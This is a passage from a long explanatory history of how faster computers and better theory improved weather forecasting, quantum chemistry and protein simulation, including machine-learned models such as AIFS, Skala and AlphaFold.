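Sweden issued the first routine computer forecasts in late September 1954. That July, the American weather bureau, air force and navy had set up a joint unit, which later grew into the forecasting center NCEP. The unit issued its first routine computer forecast on May 6, 1955. According to *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System* (White, Yang and Tallapragada, 2018), it began with the most sophisticated model of the time, which had three layers, but forecasters found little use for it. A two-layer model also failed. The unit then went back to a single-layer model, which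 at first did no better but was simple enough for the staff to find out what was wrong.

The single-layer model clearly improved forecasts at the 500 hPa level in 1958, with better numerical methods and starting maps drawn up by computer. This was eight years after ENIAC's forecasts and three years after the American unit began issuing forecasts.

The official scores for forecasts about a day and a half ahead over North America show the change. Hirano lists them in *The Limited-Area Fine-Mesh Model 36-Hour S1 Score Record*.

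| Year | S1 at sea level | S1 at 500 hPa |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 64.9 | no record |
| 1955 | 63.7 | 53.6 |
| 1960 | 63.7 | 46.4 |
| 1970 | 52.0 | 39.2 |
| 1980 | 49.3 | 29.5 |
| 1990 | 37.2 | 22.0 |

At 500 hPa, the score fell by 4.8 points between 1958 and 1959, more than in the previous three years together. Sea-level charts, which are closer to the weather that people experience, hardly improved until the 1960s.

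People drew these official charts until February 1975, and from the 1950s onward they had the computer's output to consult. The computer's own sea-level charts were worse than theirs for a long time. From 1966 to 1975, human charts scored about 16 percent better than the average from before mid-1966, while the main model's charts scored about 9 percent better. The forecasters had an advantage, since their surface readings were about six hours newer. The model on its own did not reach the level that people had achieved with its help until the late 1970s.

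Forecasts also became useful further ahead. Meteorologists often measure this with the anomaly correlation, which compares predicted and actual departures from normal weather. A perfect forecast scores 1, and they treat 0.6 as the limit of usefulness. White and colleagues report that the American global model first stayed above 0.6 through five days in tests for February and March 1985. By 2017, the leading centers' models stayed above it for about eight days, a gain of roughly one day per decade, which is the usual rule of thumb.

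People took time to trust the longer forecasts. In March 1993, the American model predicted a huge storm on the East Coast at least five days ahead. But airlines kept flying until the snow grounded their planes, and then took days to dig them out. When forecasters predicted another blizzard in January 1996, the airlines moved their planes out of its path.

### Dividing the credit

Faster computers allowed finer grids. The cells of the American global model shrank from about 375 kilometers in 1980 to 13 kilometers in 2018, while its layers increased from 12 to 64. These changes alone imply roughly 130,000 times as much arithmetic. A fairly clean test of the benefit came in January 1978, when the weather service roughly halved the grid spacing of its main model. The model's sea-level score improved from 54.8 to 50.5 within a year.

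A finer grid did not always improve forecasts. In 1998 NCEP introduced one that misplaced tropical storms and overstated their strength. The center lacked the computing power to test corrections at full resolution, so it went back to a coarser grid, which gave better forecasts. It restored the finer one in January 2000, after buying a new computer.

Satellites measure the atmosphere over oceans and other places with few weather balloons. White and colleagues cite a finding that satellite temperature readings extended useful forecasts by three days in the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean, but made little difference in the Northern.

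Data assimilation combines new observations with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the forecast for a town is 10 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 13 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, the best estimate is 12.4 °C, with a typical error of 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of the forecast or the thermometer. A weather center does this for the whole globe at once. In 2005, the American system took in about 200 million readings from one satellite instrument every six hours and used 850,000 of them.

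An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. Forecasters can be more confident where the forecasts agree, and averaging the forecasts removes unpredictable details. American and European centers began running ensembles in December 1992. By 2017, the ensemble average stayed useful 1.4 to 1.9 days longer than a single forecast.

These contributions overlap, since assimilation and ensembles both need a lot of computing. But two comparisons separate the effect of better observations from that of the other contributions. The weather service kept running an older regional model after 1981 without major changes. By 1993, that model's score at 500 hPa had improved by 3.4 points, while the score of the main model, which the service kept developing, had improved by 9.4. At sea level, the older model's score improved by 1.3 points and the main model's by 15.2.

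White and colleagues made a similar comparison using forecasts from a system much like that of 2010, started from observations from each year since 1979. Better observations raised the system's skill by a few points in the Northern Hemisphere and considerably more in the Southern, but improvements to the forecasting system had raised skill much more. Neither test is perfect, because an old system may be unable to use new kinds of data. Still, they suggest that most of the gain came from better use of the observations and of the faster computers that processed them.

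### Why each extra day is harder

The growth of small errors that Lorenz discovered explains why forecasts lengthened so slowly. Suppose errors double every two days. If the starting error is *e* and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, it lasts

days = 2 × log₂(*E*/*e*)

If errors double every two days, a forecast with a starting error one-sixteenth of the useless level stays useful for four doublings, or eight days. Each halving of the starting error adds two more days. The returns are therefore logarithmic, as they were in the statistical estimates for NOAA's temperature forecasts. Gaining one day per decade would mean cutting the starting error by about 29 percent every decade.

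Weather forecasting improves in small steps. White and colleagues describe a new assimilation method introduced in 2012 as a major improvement. It extended useful forecasts in the Northern Hemisphere by 2.6 hours in summer and 5.3 hours in winter.

Even this is too optimistic, because errors in small features double faster than errors in large ones. As measurements improve, the remaining errors are in smaller and faster-changing features, so each halving of the error extends the forecast by less. If the first halving added two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on, the total gain would never exceed four days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks. According to White and colleagues, forecasts of the broadest patterns are useful for nine or ten days or more, and those of smaller systems for only five or six.

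### AI weather models

Since about 2022, forecasters have had machine-learned models, which are trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one without solving equations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather were early examples. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that summer.

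ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the center's physics model for most variables, at ranges of up to 15 days. This gives up to an extra day of warning for rain and snow, about as much as a decade of progress at the old rate. AIFS is also much better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones. Version 2, which ECMWF (2026) launched in May, also beats the physics model on snow cover and on waves in the medium range. On the same day, the center stopped running outside groups' AI models in real time. In an interview that November, *Meteo, l'intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia*, Ruggieri (2026) reported that, in the view of ECMWF's Peter Dueben, learned models had overtaken traditional ones in the medium range.

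The physics model still has some advantages. AIFS tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, and its grid cells are 31 kilometers wide, compared with 9 for the physics model. When ECMWF compared its two ensembles with measurements from weather stations, the AI ensemble was better for temperature at all forecast ranges but worse for wind near the ground.

AI models also depend heavily on the simulations they outperform. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), most of them are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather, and start each forecast from the physics model's estimate of current conditions. That estimate comes from data assimilation, which relies on decades of work on simulation.

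The dependence has caused failures. After an update to ECMWF's physics model changed the soil moisture figures, AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) called the problem "Rain Pox" in its slides and explained that AIFS had learned a false connection between wet soil and rainfall. The center corrected the soil data and retrained AIFS to give soil moisture less weight. The first AI ensemble also did worse when ECMWF started it from test data for the physics model's 2026 upgrade, so the center had to adapt the second version to the new data and launch it on the same day as the upgrade.

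This dependence may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns only from observations, with no reanalysis and no starting estimate from the physics model. It uses the latest 30 hours of measurements and can produce a forecast within minutes of their arrival. By November 2026 it was running every day, though it used only some of the available observations and was not yet part of the center's official forecasts. In December, Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. At that range, forecasters try to predict average conditions, because chaos makes the weather on a particular day unpredictable.

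## Faster machines or better theory in quantum chemistry?

Quantum chemists calculate the properties of molecules from the laws that govern electrons. Those laws have hardly changed since the 1920s, and the calculations don't depend on a network of observations as weather forecasts do, so it is easier to separate the effect of faster computers from that of better ideas. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known but led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". According to *Quantum chemistry* (2025), a history of the field, the challenge from then on was to find workable approximations.

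The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, describes all of a molecule's electrons at once. A water molecule has ten electrons with three coordinates each, so a grid with ten values for each coordinate would have 10³⁰ points. A grid is therefore impractical, as it was for the rigid disks at Los Alamos.

### The Hartree–Fock method

In 1928 Douglas Hartree proposed treating each electron as if it moved in the average field of all the others. The calculation starts with a guess at the cloud of charge each electron forms. The next steps are to calculate the average repulsion on each electron from these clouds and solve the equation for one electron at a time, which gives a new set of clouds. These steps are repeated with the new clouds until the clouds stop changing.

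Suppose an atom has two electrons, and the width of each one's cloud is 1.4 minus 0.4 times the width of the other's (an invented rule). Starting from a guess of 0.5, applying the rule repeatedly gives 1.2, 0.92, 1.03 and 0.99. The widths are approaching 1, where applying the rule again changes nothing.

In 1930, Vladimir Fock added a correction for the rule that two electrons can't share the same state. The resulting Hartree–Fock method still leaves out correlation, the tendency of electrons to avoid one another from moment to moment. For a neon atom, the method gives more than 99 percent of the total energy, but the remainder is over 100 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed of the reaction tenfold.

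### Basis functions and matrices

Atoms are round, which simplifies the equations enough to solve them by hand. Molecules are not. In 1951 Clemens Roothaan and George Hall independently avoided the problem by writing each electron's wave as a sum of fixed functions centered on the atoms:

φ = c₁χ₁ + c₂χ₂ + c₃χ₃ + …

The functions χ are the basis set, and the only unknowns are the numbers c. The Hartree–Fock equations then become

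FC = SCε

where C is a table of the unknown numbers, S records how much the basis functions overlap, ε contains the energies, and F contains the forces on each electron, including the average repulsion. F depends on C, so the calculation still goes round in a loop, but each round is now ordinary matrix arithmetic, which computers do well.

Most of the work is calculating the repulsions, because each one involves four basis functions. Ten functions give 1,540 different repulsions, and twenty give 22,155. With realistic functions, which fall off as e^(−r) with distance r from the nucleus, the repulsions were extremely hard to calculate when the four functions belonged to different atoms.

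In 1950 Samuel Francis Boys suggested using Gaussian functions, which fall off as e^(−r²), because the product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian centered between them. For example, e^(−x²) times e^(−(x−2)²) equals e^(−2) times e^(−2(x−1)²). A repulsion involving four atoms therefore reduces to one between two clouds, which has a simple formula. Gaussians have the wrong shape, so it takes several to imitate one realistic function. The extra arithmetic makes the method better suited to a computer than to a person with a desk calculator.

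Early calculations in quantum chemistry were slow and awkward. In the 1960s the chemist Sigrid Peyerimhoff carried suitcases of punched cards to computer centers to run calculations on very small molecules, and a border guard who mixed up the cards could ruin the job.

### The cost of a larger molecule

Coupled cluster methods start from Hartree–Fock and add correlation by considering how electrons move in pairs, threes and so on. Density functional theory works with the total density of electrons instead of the many-electron wave function. The table shows how the amount of computation each method needs grows with the size of the molecule, *N*. The waiting time assumes that the cost of computing halves every two years, as Nordhaus found for the period up to 1980.

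| Method | Cost grows as | Cost of doubling the molecule | Wait for the same budget to cover it | Growth in molecule size from 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory, simpler versions | *N*³ | 8 times | 6 years | 10 times |
| Hartree–Fock, and hybrid density functionals | *N*⁴ | 16 times | 8 years | 5.6 times |
| Coupled cluster with pairs | *N*⁶ | 64 times | 12 years | 3.2 times |
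| Coupled cluster with pairs and approximate threes | *N*⁷ | 128 times | 14 years | 2.7 times |

The figures for density functional theory come from *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025), while *Quantum chemistry* gives *N*⁴ for the theory's conventional form as well. The computation needed for an exact solution grows far faster, at an exponential rate.

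Better algorithms can lower these powers. Distant electrons barely affect each other, so a program that ignores or simplifies their interactions can make the amount of computation grow only in proportion to the size of the molecule. In 2013 chemists used such a shortcut to run a coupled cluster calculation on an entire small protein. They did this only to test whether the program would finish, and learned nothing about the protein.

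### The shape of methylene

For decades experimenters had little reason to trust these calculations. The case of methylene (CH₂), a carbon atom with two hydrogens that exists only briefly during reactions, did most to change their minds. In 1960 Boys and J. M. Foster calculated that the molecule is bent, with an angle of 129 degrees. The next year Gerhard Herzberg, the leading expert on the spectra of small molecules, concluded from the light methylene absorbs that the molecule was straight or nearly so. Most chemists believed Herzberg, and some took the disagreement as evidence that such calculations were unreliable.

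In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer did a more thorough calculation and got a bond angle of 135 degrees. At about the same time, experimenters trapped methylene in solids at 4 degrees above absolute zero and measured how its unpaired electrons responded to a magnetic field. The first spectrum showed that the molecule was bent, according to *An electron paramagnetic resonance study of methylene*. Herzberg reinterpreted his own data in 1971 and agreed. When he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that December, Claesson's *Award ceremony speech* still described methylene as linear in its ground state. The best modern value for the angle is 133.9 degrees.

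A second dispute followed over the energy needed to raise methylene from its lowest energy state to the next. Calculations in the early 1970s gave about 11 kcal/mol, but a 1976 experiment gave 19.5. Later experiments found 9. Some of the molecules in the 1976 experiment had already been vibrating, which distorted the result.

Computing power explains only part of the ten-year delay in settling methylene's shape. A calculation gave roughly the right bond angle in 1960, but chemists could not tell that it was right. Faster machines helped by letting them improve a calculation step by step and check whether the answer held, but chemists also needed new measurements to be sure.

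### Density functional theory

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a molecule depends only on its electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The density has three coordinates no matter how many electrons there are, so the grid for water shrinks from 10³⁰ points to 1,000. But the proof did not provide a formula for calculating the energy from the density.

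Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham supplied most of one in 1965. They replaced the real electrons with imaginary ones that have the same total density but do not repel each other individually. The energy is then

E = (motion of the imaginary electrons) + (attraction to the nuclei) + (repulsion between charge clouds) + E_xc

The theory gives exact expressions for the first three terms. The last term, the exchange–correlation functional, contains everything else, including how electrons avoid one another. The theory would be exact with the right functional, but nobody knows what that functional is, so every practical calculation uses an approximation.

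Kohn and Sham's approximation treated each small region of a molecule as part of a uniform gas of electrons. This works fairly well in metals, and physicists were using it for solids by the 1970s. In molecules, where the electron density changes sharply, the error in the energy needed to pull a small molecule apart was typically more than 30 kcal/mol. A faster computer would not have reduced this error, just as it would not have improved Richardson's forecast.

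During the 1980s Axel Becke and others improved the functional by accounting for how steeply the density changes. In 1993 Becke mixed in part of the Hartree–Fock exchange energy, in proportions he fitted to measurements, and the average error for a standard set of small molecules fell to 2.4 kcal/mol. A version of this hybrid, B3LYP, became the most popular functional in chemistry.

### GAUSSIAN and the spread of calculation

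The better functionals could spread quickly because many chemists already had a suitable program. John Pople's group at Carnegie Mellon University had released GAUSSIAN 70, named after Boys's functions, in 1970. Its users did not have to write their own code for the repulsions. It also came with standard basis sets, so people in different laboratories could run the same calculation and compare results.

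Kohn and Sham's equations can take the same form as Roothaan's, FC = SCε, with a different F. In the early 1990s, Pople's and Nicholas Handy's groups showed how to solve them within a Hartree–Fock program. GAUSSIAN soon included them, and a chemist could switch from Hartree–Fock to Kohn–Sham by changing a word or two in an input file.

Kohn and Pople shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Kohn for density functional theory and Pople for computational methods. In 2014, Nature listed the 100 most-cited papers, and twelve were about density functional theory. Two of them, both on ingredients of B3LYP, were in the top ten, well above the theory's founding papers of 1964 and 1965. Chemists cite a functional whenever they use it, so these rankings reflect how widely a method is used more than how original it was.

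### Causes of the delay

The dates below show when each theory appeared and when chemists could readily use it. The later dates are approximate, and those for coupled cluster theory come from Bartlett (1989), whose group wrote one of the first general programs.

| Method | Theory | General use or program | Years | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | 1930 | 1970 | 40 | Computers, and a form of the equations that suited them |
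| Coupled cluster | 1966 | 1978 | 12 | Programs and computing power |
| Density functional theory for molecules | 1965 | About 1993 | 28 | Accurate functionals |

Hartree–Fock is the best example of latent demand, but the computer would not have been enough without the work of Boys, Roothaan and Hall. Density functional theory caught on late mostly because the theory lacked a functional accurate enough to be worth using. Programs for molecules existed by the mid-1970s, nearly twenty years before most chemists took an interest, and the machines of the time could run them on small molecules.

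*Quantum chemistry in the 21st century* (2000) instead credits the ready availability of fast computers with starting a "golden age" of the subject. Cheap computing certainly helps to explain how many people took it up, and it also made it practical to test new functionals on dozens of molecules. But the programs improved greatly too. The developers of ORCA, another quantum chemistry program, ran a 25-year-old version and a current one on the same calculation for a molecule of 176 atoms. The newer version was about 200 times faster, while the speed of a single processor had risen only about sevenfold over the same period. (The comparison understates the gain from hardware, because computers now have many more processors.)

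More accurate energies do not always lead to better predictions. When ORCA's developers applied a fast coupled cluster method to practical problems, their results were often little better than those from ordinary density functionals. The largest errors now came from their crude treatment of the solvent and of entropy, and these errors could reach tens of kcal/mol.

### Machine-learned functionals and force fields

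Since 2025, chemists have also had a practical way to use computing power to improve theory. Luise and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala as the exchange–correlation functional. It takes the simple local information used by functionals that need less computation and learns how distant parts of the molecule affect each other. The table compares its weighted average error with those of two hybrid functionals on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 tests.

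| Functional | Error (kcal/mol) | Cost of doubling the molecule |
|---|---|---|
| B3LYP | 6.38 | 16 times |
| ωB97M-V, the best hybrid tested | 3.23 | 16 times |
| Skala-1.1 | 2.80 | 8 times |

Skala improves on the best hybrid by a modest 13 percent, but it also needs less computation, which may matter more. By August 2026 Skala also ran in CP2K, a program for simulating molecules, liquids and materials, according to *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026).

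Skala was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all computed with methods of coupled cluster quality. Those methods are too slow for routine work on large molecules, but they can produce training data from small ones. An earlier version was trained on about 150,000 examples, and Luise and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they added data from more varied chemistry.

The training data also limit Skala. On 183 small molecules of the kind the training methods handle well, its average error in the energy needed to separate the atoms is 0.92 kcal/mol, which is within chemical accuracy. Adding 17 harder molecules raises the average to 1.23, so the error for those 17 averages between 4 and 5. Skala is also worse than B3LYP at comparing different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, with an error of 8.16 kcal/mol against 2.40. Chemists have trusted good averages before and been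 misled. One highly rated conventional functional missed the energy barrier of a catalytic reaction by more than 10 kcal/mol, enough to make the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about 20 million.

Machine-learned force fields leave out the electrons and predict the forces on atoms directly, so they can simulate much larger systems for longer. But most of them learn from density functional calculations and, as Luise and colleagues point out, inherit their errors. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset, for example, contains more than 100 million calculations with ωB97M-V, which took about six billion processor-hours. A force field that reproduced all of them perfectly would still be no more accurate than ωB97M-V.

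## Why did protein simulation take decades to predict well?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that the sequence of amino acids alone can determine the shape. In principle, a computer could start with a stretched-out chain and calculate how its atoms move until it folds. Researchers first simulated the motion of a protein in 1977, but it took until about 2010 to fold two different kinds of small protein correctly with a single set of equations. Ten years later the AI program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as experiments, without simulating folding.

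### Molecular dynamics

Simulators of proteins use molecular dynamics, the method that Alder and Wainwright applied to hard spheres. Quantum calculations are far too slow to repeat for every movement of a whole protein, so a simpler formula, the force field, gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. A typical one is

E = Σ k(b − b₀)² + Σ h(θ − θ₀)² + Σ V[1 + cos(nφ − δ)] + Σ (A/r¹² − B/r⁶) + Σ Cq₁q₂/r

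The first three sums cover the length b of each bond, the angle θ between neighboring bonds and the twist φ around a bond. The other two cover pairs of atoms not bonded to each other, a distance r apart. They give the short-range attraction and repulsion between the atoms and the electrical force between their charges, q₁ and q₂. According to *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* (Lindorff-Larsen, Maragakis and colleagues, 2012), researchers mostly chose the remaining constants to fit quantum calculations or experiments on small molecules that resemble parts of proteins.

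The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves. Newton's second law then gives its motion over a short time step, Δt:

new velocity = old velocity + (force / mass) × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

Suppose a bond between two carbon atoms is 0.05 ångströms too long (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a meter). If the bond has a typical stiffness and one atom is held still, the other moves back, reducing the excess to about 0.046 Å after the first step, 0.037 Å after the second and 0.026 Å after the third. At the fifth step, the atom overshoots and the bond becomes slightly too short. A real program calculates the movement of every atom at once, including those in the surrounding water.

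The time step is usually about two femtoseconds, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Much longer steps would make the simulation unstable, as they did for the copper rod, because chemical bonds vibrate within tens of femtoseconds. Simulating a millisecond therefore takes 500 billion steps. Extra processors can share the work within a step, but the steps must still run one after another.

### From picoseconds to a millisecond

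McCammon, Gelin and Karplus (1977), in *Dynamics of folded proteins*, simulated BPTI, a small protein from cattle, for 9.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), starting from its known folded shape and leaving out the water. The run was far too short to show folding, but it was useful almost immediately because it helped persuade biologists that proteins move constantly, unlike the rigid brass models then in use.

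*Pathways to a Protein Folding Intermediate Observed in a 1-Microsecond Simulation* (Duan and Kollman, 1998) simulated an unfolded chain of 36 amino acids, part of the protein villin, in about 3,000 water molecules. The chain collapsed and formed some of the right coils. It held a shape resembling the real protein's for about 150 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) but never reached the real shape. The one-microsecond run took about two months on each of two Cray supercomputers, using 256 processors at a time. At that rate, simulating a millisecond would have taken more than 300 years.

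Duan and Kollman thought simulations might cover the whole folding of a small protein "within a few years". Ten years later, Freddolino, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Ten-microsecond molecular dynamics simulation of a fast-folding WW domain*, simulated a different small protein for ten times as long, and it did not fold either.

The next jump came from Anton, a computer built solely for molecular dynamics. D. E. Shaw Research, a New York laboratory founded by the computer scientist and investor David Shaw, designed its specialized hardware. *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (Shaw, 2010) reported a one-millisecond simulation of BPTI, this time in water. The run took about 100 days, according to Bio-IT World's *Watching Proteins Fold with Anton* (2010), so at two femtoseconds a step Anton completed about 58,000 steps a second.

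| Year | Protein | Longest run | Computer | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | BPTI, without water | 9.2 picoseconds | Mainframe | |
| 1998 | Part of villin | 1 microsecond | Cray T3D and T3E | 15 months |
| 2008 | WW domain | 10 microseconds | General-purpose supercomputer | 36 months |
| 2010 | BPTI, in water | 1 millisecond | Anton | 4 months |

From 1977 to 2010 the longest simulated time grew about 100-million-fold, doubling every 15 months on average. Computing costs had halved only about every two years up to 1980. The amount of computation grew even more than the simulated time, because the simulations also got larger, from about 500 atoms in 1977 to nearly 10,000 in 1998, most of them in the water. Up to 2008, before the special-purpose machine Anton, the simulated time doubled every 19 months. At that pace the first millisecond simulation would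 have come in about 2018, so Anton saved roughly eight years.

A one-millisecond simulation is still too short to study folding in many proteins. *Information flow and protein dynamics* gives the rule that a simulation must last about ten times as long as the slowest process it is meant to study, and many proteins take more than about 100 microseconds to fold.

Others tried to get around the limit with many short runs. Snow, Nguyen and colleagues (2002), in *Absolute comparison of simulated and experimental protein-folding dynamics*, used distributed computing to produce tens of thousands of runs of 5 to 20 nanoseconds, totaling 700 microseconds. If a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average and is equally likely to fold at any moment, about one 20-nanosecond run in 500 should catch it folding. But the change from unfolded to folded itself took an average of 0.4 microseconds for the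 WW domain in simulations on Anton, 20 times as long as the longest of those short runs.

### Errors in the force field

Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues name two obstacles to useful simulations: runs too short to sample the shapes a protein can take, and force fields that give the wrong energies. While runs were short, researchers could not easily tell which of the two had caused a failure. For example, the WW domain that failed to fold in a 10-microsecond simulation in 2008 takes an average of 13.3 microseconds to fold in experiments. Even in a perfect simulation of that length, the protein would have had a 47 percent chance of not folding.

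In *Force Field Bias in Protein Folding Simulations* (2009), Freddolino, Park and colleagues traced the misfolding to their force field. They calculated the difference in free energy between the misfolded shapes and the correct one. Free energy determines how much of its time a protein spends in each state. The force field favored the misfolded shapes, so a longer run would not have fixed the problem.

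Small errors in the force field matter because a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one. Suppose a chain of 35 amino acids is 2 kcal/mol more stable folded than unfolded. At room temperature, it is then folded 97 percent of the time. If the force field underestimates each amino acid's contribution to that stability by 0.11 kcal/mol, the errors add up to about 4 kcal/mol, and the simulated protein is folded only about 3 percent of the time.

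In short runs this may go unnoticed, since a protein that starts in its correct shape can stay there for a while even if the force field favors another. Faster machines allowed longer runs, in which proteins had time to reach the wrong shapes, so researchers could see the errors and had a way to correct them. With a revised force field, Anton folded both the WW domain, made of flat strands, and a variant of the villin fragment, made of coils, to within about 1 Å of their measured shapes. In two further runs of 100 microseconds each, the WW domain folded or unfolded 15 times. Its average folding time was about 10 microseconds, close to the measured 14. But the simulated protein melted at a temperature about 40 degrees too high.

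Many force fields were biased toward coils or strands, so it was important that a force field could fold both kinds of protein. According to *Tackling Force-Field Bias in Protein Folding Simulations* (2010), researchers usually had to choose a force field to suit the protein's known structure, which they could not do when predicting an unknown one. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues tested eight force fields on a villin variant and a WW domain. Six folded villin, five folded the WW domain and four folded both. In runs as long as theirs, a perfect force field should have folded and unfolded each protein about five times, but none produced more than one folding and one unfolding of the WW domain. Newer force fields generally did better.

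*How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen et al., 2011) reports the broadest success. Using a single force field, simulations on Anton folded 11 of 12 small proteins to their correct structures. The twelfth was unstable, and the team replaced it with a relative that did fold. The simulations totaled about 8 milliseconds and contained more than 400 folding or unfolding events. But all the proteins had 80 amino acids or fewer, and the team chose them largely because they fold fast.

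Force fields have remained a problem since then. Robustelli, Piana and Shaw (2018), in *Developing a molecular dynamics force field for both folded and disordered protein*, compared six of them with more than 9,000 measurements on 21 proteins and shorter chains. None was accurate for both folded proteins and disordered ones, which have no fixed shape. A revised force field did much better on both. Yet *The Role of Force Fields and Water Models in Protein Folding* (2024) found that one modern combination of force field and water model predicts that chignolin, a chain of ten amino acids, is mostly folded, while another predicts that it is mostly unfolded.

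### Prediction without folding

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold instead looks up the sequences of related proteins from many species and uses them to work out which parts of the chain touch. Suppose a positively charged amino acid sits next to a negatively charged one in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may fold badly unless a second mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart on the chain.

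The program keeps one table of the related sequences and another of every pair of positions in the protein, and uses each to update the other. It also makes the pairs consistent. If position A is 5 Å from position B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 Å apart. A second stage turns the tables into a three-dimensional structure, starting with every amino acid at the same point and moving them all into place. These movements are steps in a calculation and do not represent the path a protein takes as it folds.

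In CASP14, a blind test held in 2020, organizers gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures were not yet public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å. AlphaFold's first version had also won the previous contest, in 2018, but with a median error of 6.6 Å, according to *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023).

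Its main training data were structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. By 2021 experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, each taking months to years. At six months each, that would be 50,000 years of labor. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new version on these and the measured structures.

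AlphaFold outputs atomic positions and an estimate of how reliable each part of the structure is. Its output does not include how the protein moves, how fast it folds or how strongly a drug binds to it. In the millisecond simulation, for example, BPTI moved among at least five shapes. It spent 27 percent of the time in the shape known from crystals and 56 percent in another that experiments had suggested. An energy error of a few times kT made these proportions wrong, but a single predicted structure does not provide any proportions.

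### Binding strength and motion

Drug designers use molecular dynamics to predict which of two similar molecules will bind more strongly to a protein. They gradually change molecule A into molecule B in the simulation, once inside the protein and once in water, and compare the free energy that each change requires. If the change takes 5.0 kcal/mol in the protein and 6.4 in water, B binds more strongly by 1.4 kcal/mol, or about ten times as tightly. Molecules can't change this way in a test tube, but the difference is the same as the one found by measuring how strongly each molecule binds.

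In 2015 a team led by the software company Schrödinger tested this method on eight proteins and about 200 molecules. The typical error was a little over 1 kcal/mol, or roughly a factor of six in binding strength. This is accurate enough to help chemists decide which molecules to make first, but not to replace measurement. The method works best when the two molecules differ only slightly and the structure of the protein with a similar molecule attached is already known. Boltz-2, a learned model released in 2025 by researchers at MIT and the company Recursion, came close to the accuracy of such simulations on some standard tests with about a thousandth of the computation.

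Other learned models predict a protein's range of shapes. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in *Science* in 2025, can generate thousands of structures an hour on a single graphics processor, with errors of around 1 kcal/mol in the energies that determine how common each shape is. It was trained partly on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulation, so it depends on simulation much as AI weather models do. BioEmu does not show the order in which a protein changes shape or how long each change takes, both of which molecular dynamics calculates directly.

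### Detour or separate tool

Predicting a protein's structure does not seem to require simulating how it folds. Duan and Kollman had hoped that understanding folding would improve structure prediction, but the successful predictions came first, without that understanding. AlphaFold used a conventional force field only to tidy up its finished structures, and this did not make them more accurate. It could also handle a protein of 2,180 amino acids, 27 times as long as the largest in Anton's set of twelve. AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, according to *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction*.

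The case for simulation as a separate tool is that biologists wanted to know more than a protein's shape. Rothman compares AlphaFold to Kepler, whose laws predicted the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them. Scientists still want to know how proteins fold, and simulations on Anton have provided part of the explanation. Most of the small proteins followed one main route, and parts of the structure usually formed in the same order. Earlier studies of WW domains, using runs shorter than the folding time, had suggested many parallel routes.

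The two approaches also share some history. Since the 1980s, experimenters have used molecular dynamics to refine structures from X-ray and magnetic resonance measurements, so some of AlphaFold's training data relied on it. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, had spent three years at D. E. Shaw Research and co-authored the 2010 paper on Anton. Rothman writes that Jumper left knowing he would probably never have so much computing power again, and turned to machine learning methods that needed less of it.

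Simulation was therefore a detour for predicting structures but remains useful for studying motion and binding. Predicting motion took decades because it needed both faster machines and better force fields. Structure prediction was delayed mainly by the need for measured structures, gene sequences and a way to learn from them. This fits the Rosetta@home experiment that Thompson and colleagues describe, in which extra computing alone barely improved predictions for the hardest proteins.

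## Can simulation replace physical tests?

AlphaFold learned from protein structures that each took months or years to measure. When experiments are this slow, faster calculation speeds up only part of the research. Computing would speed up research much more if simulations could replace experiments. Two groups have tried this on a large scale: the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which lost permission to explode their weapons, and aircraft manufacturers, which wanted to test fewer designs in wind tunnels.

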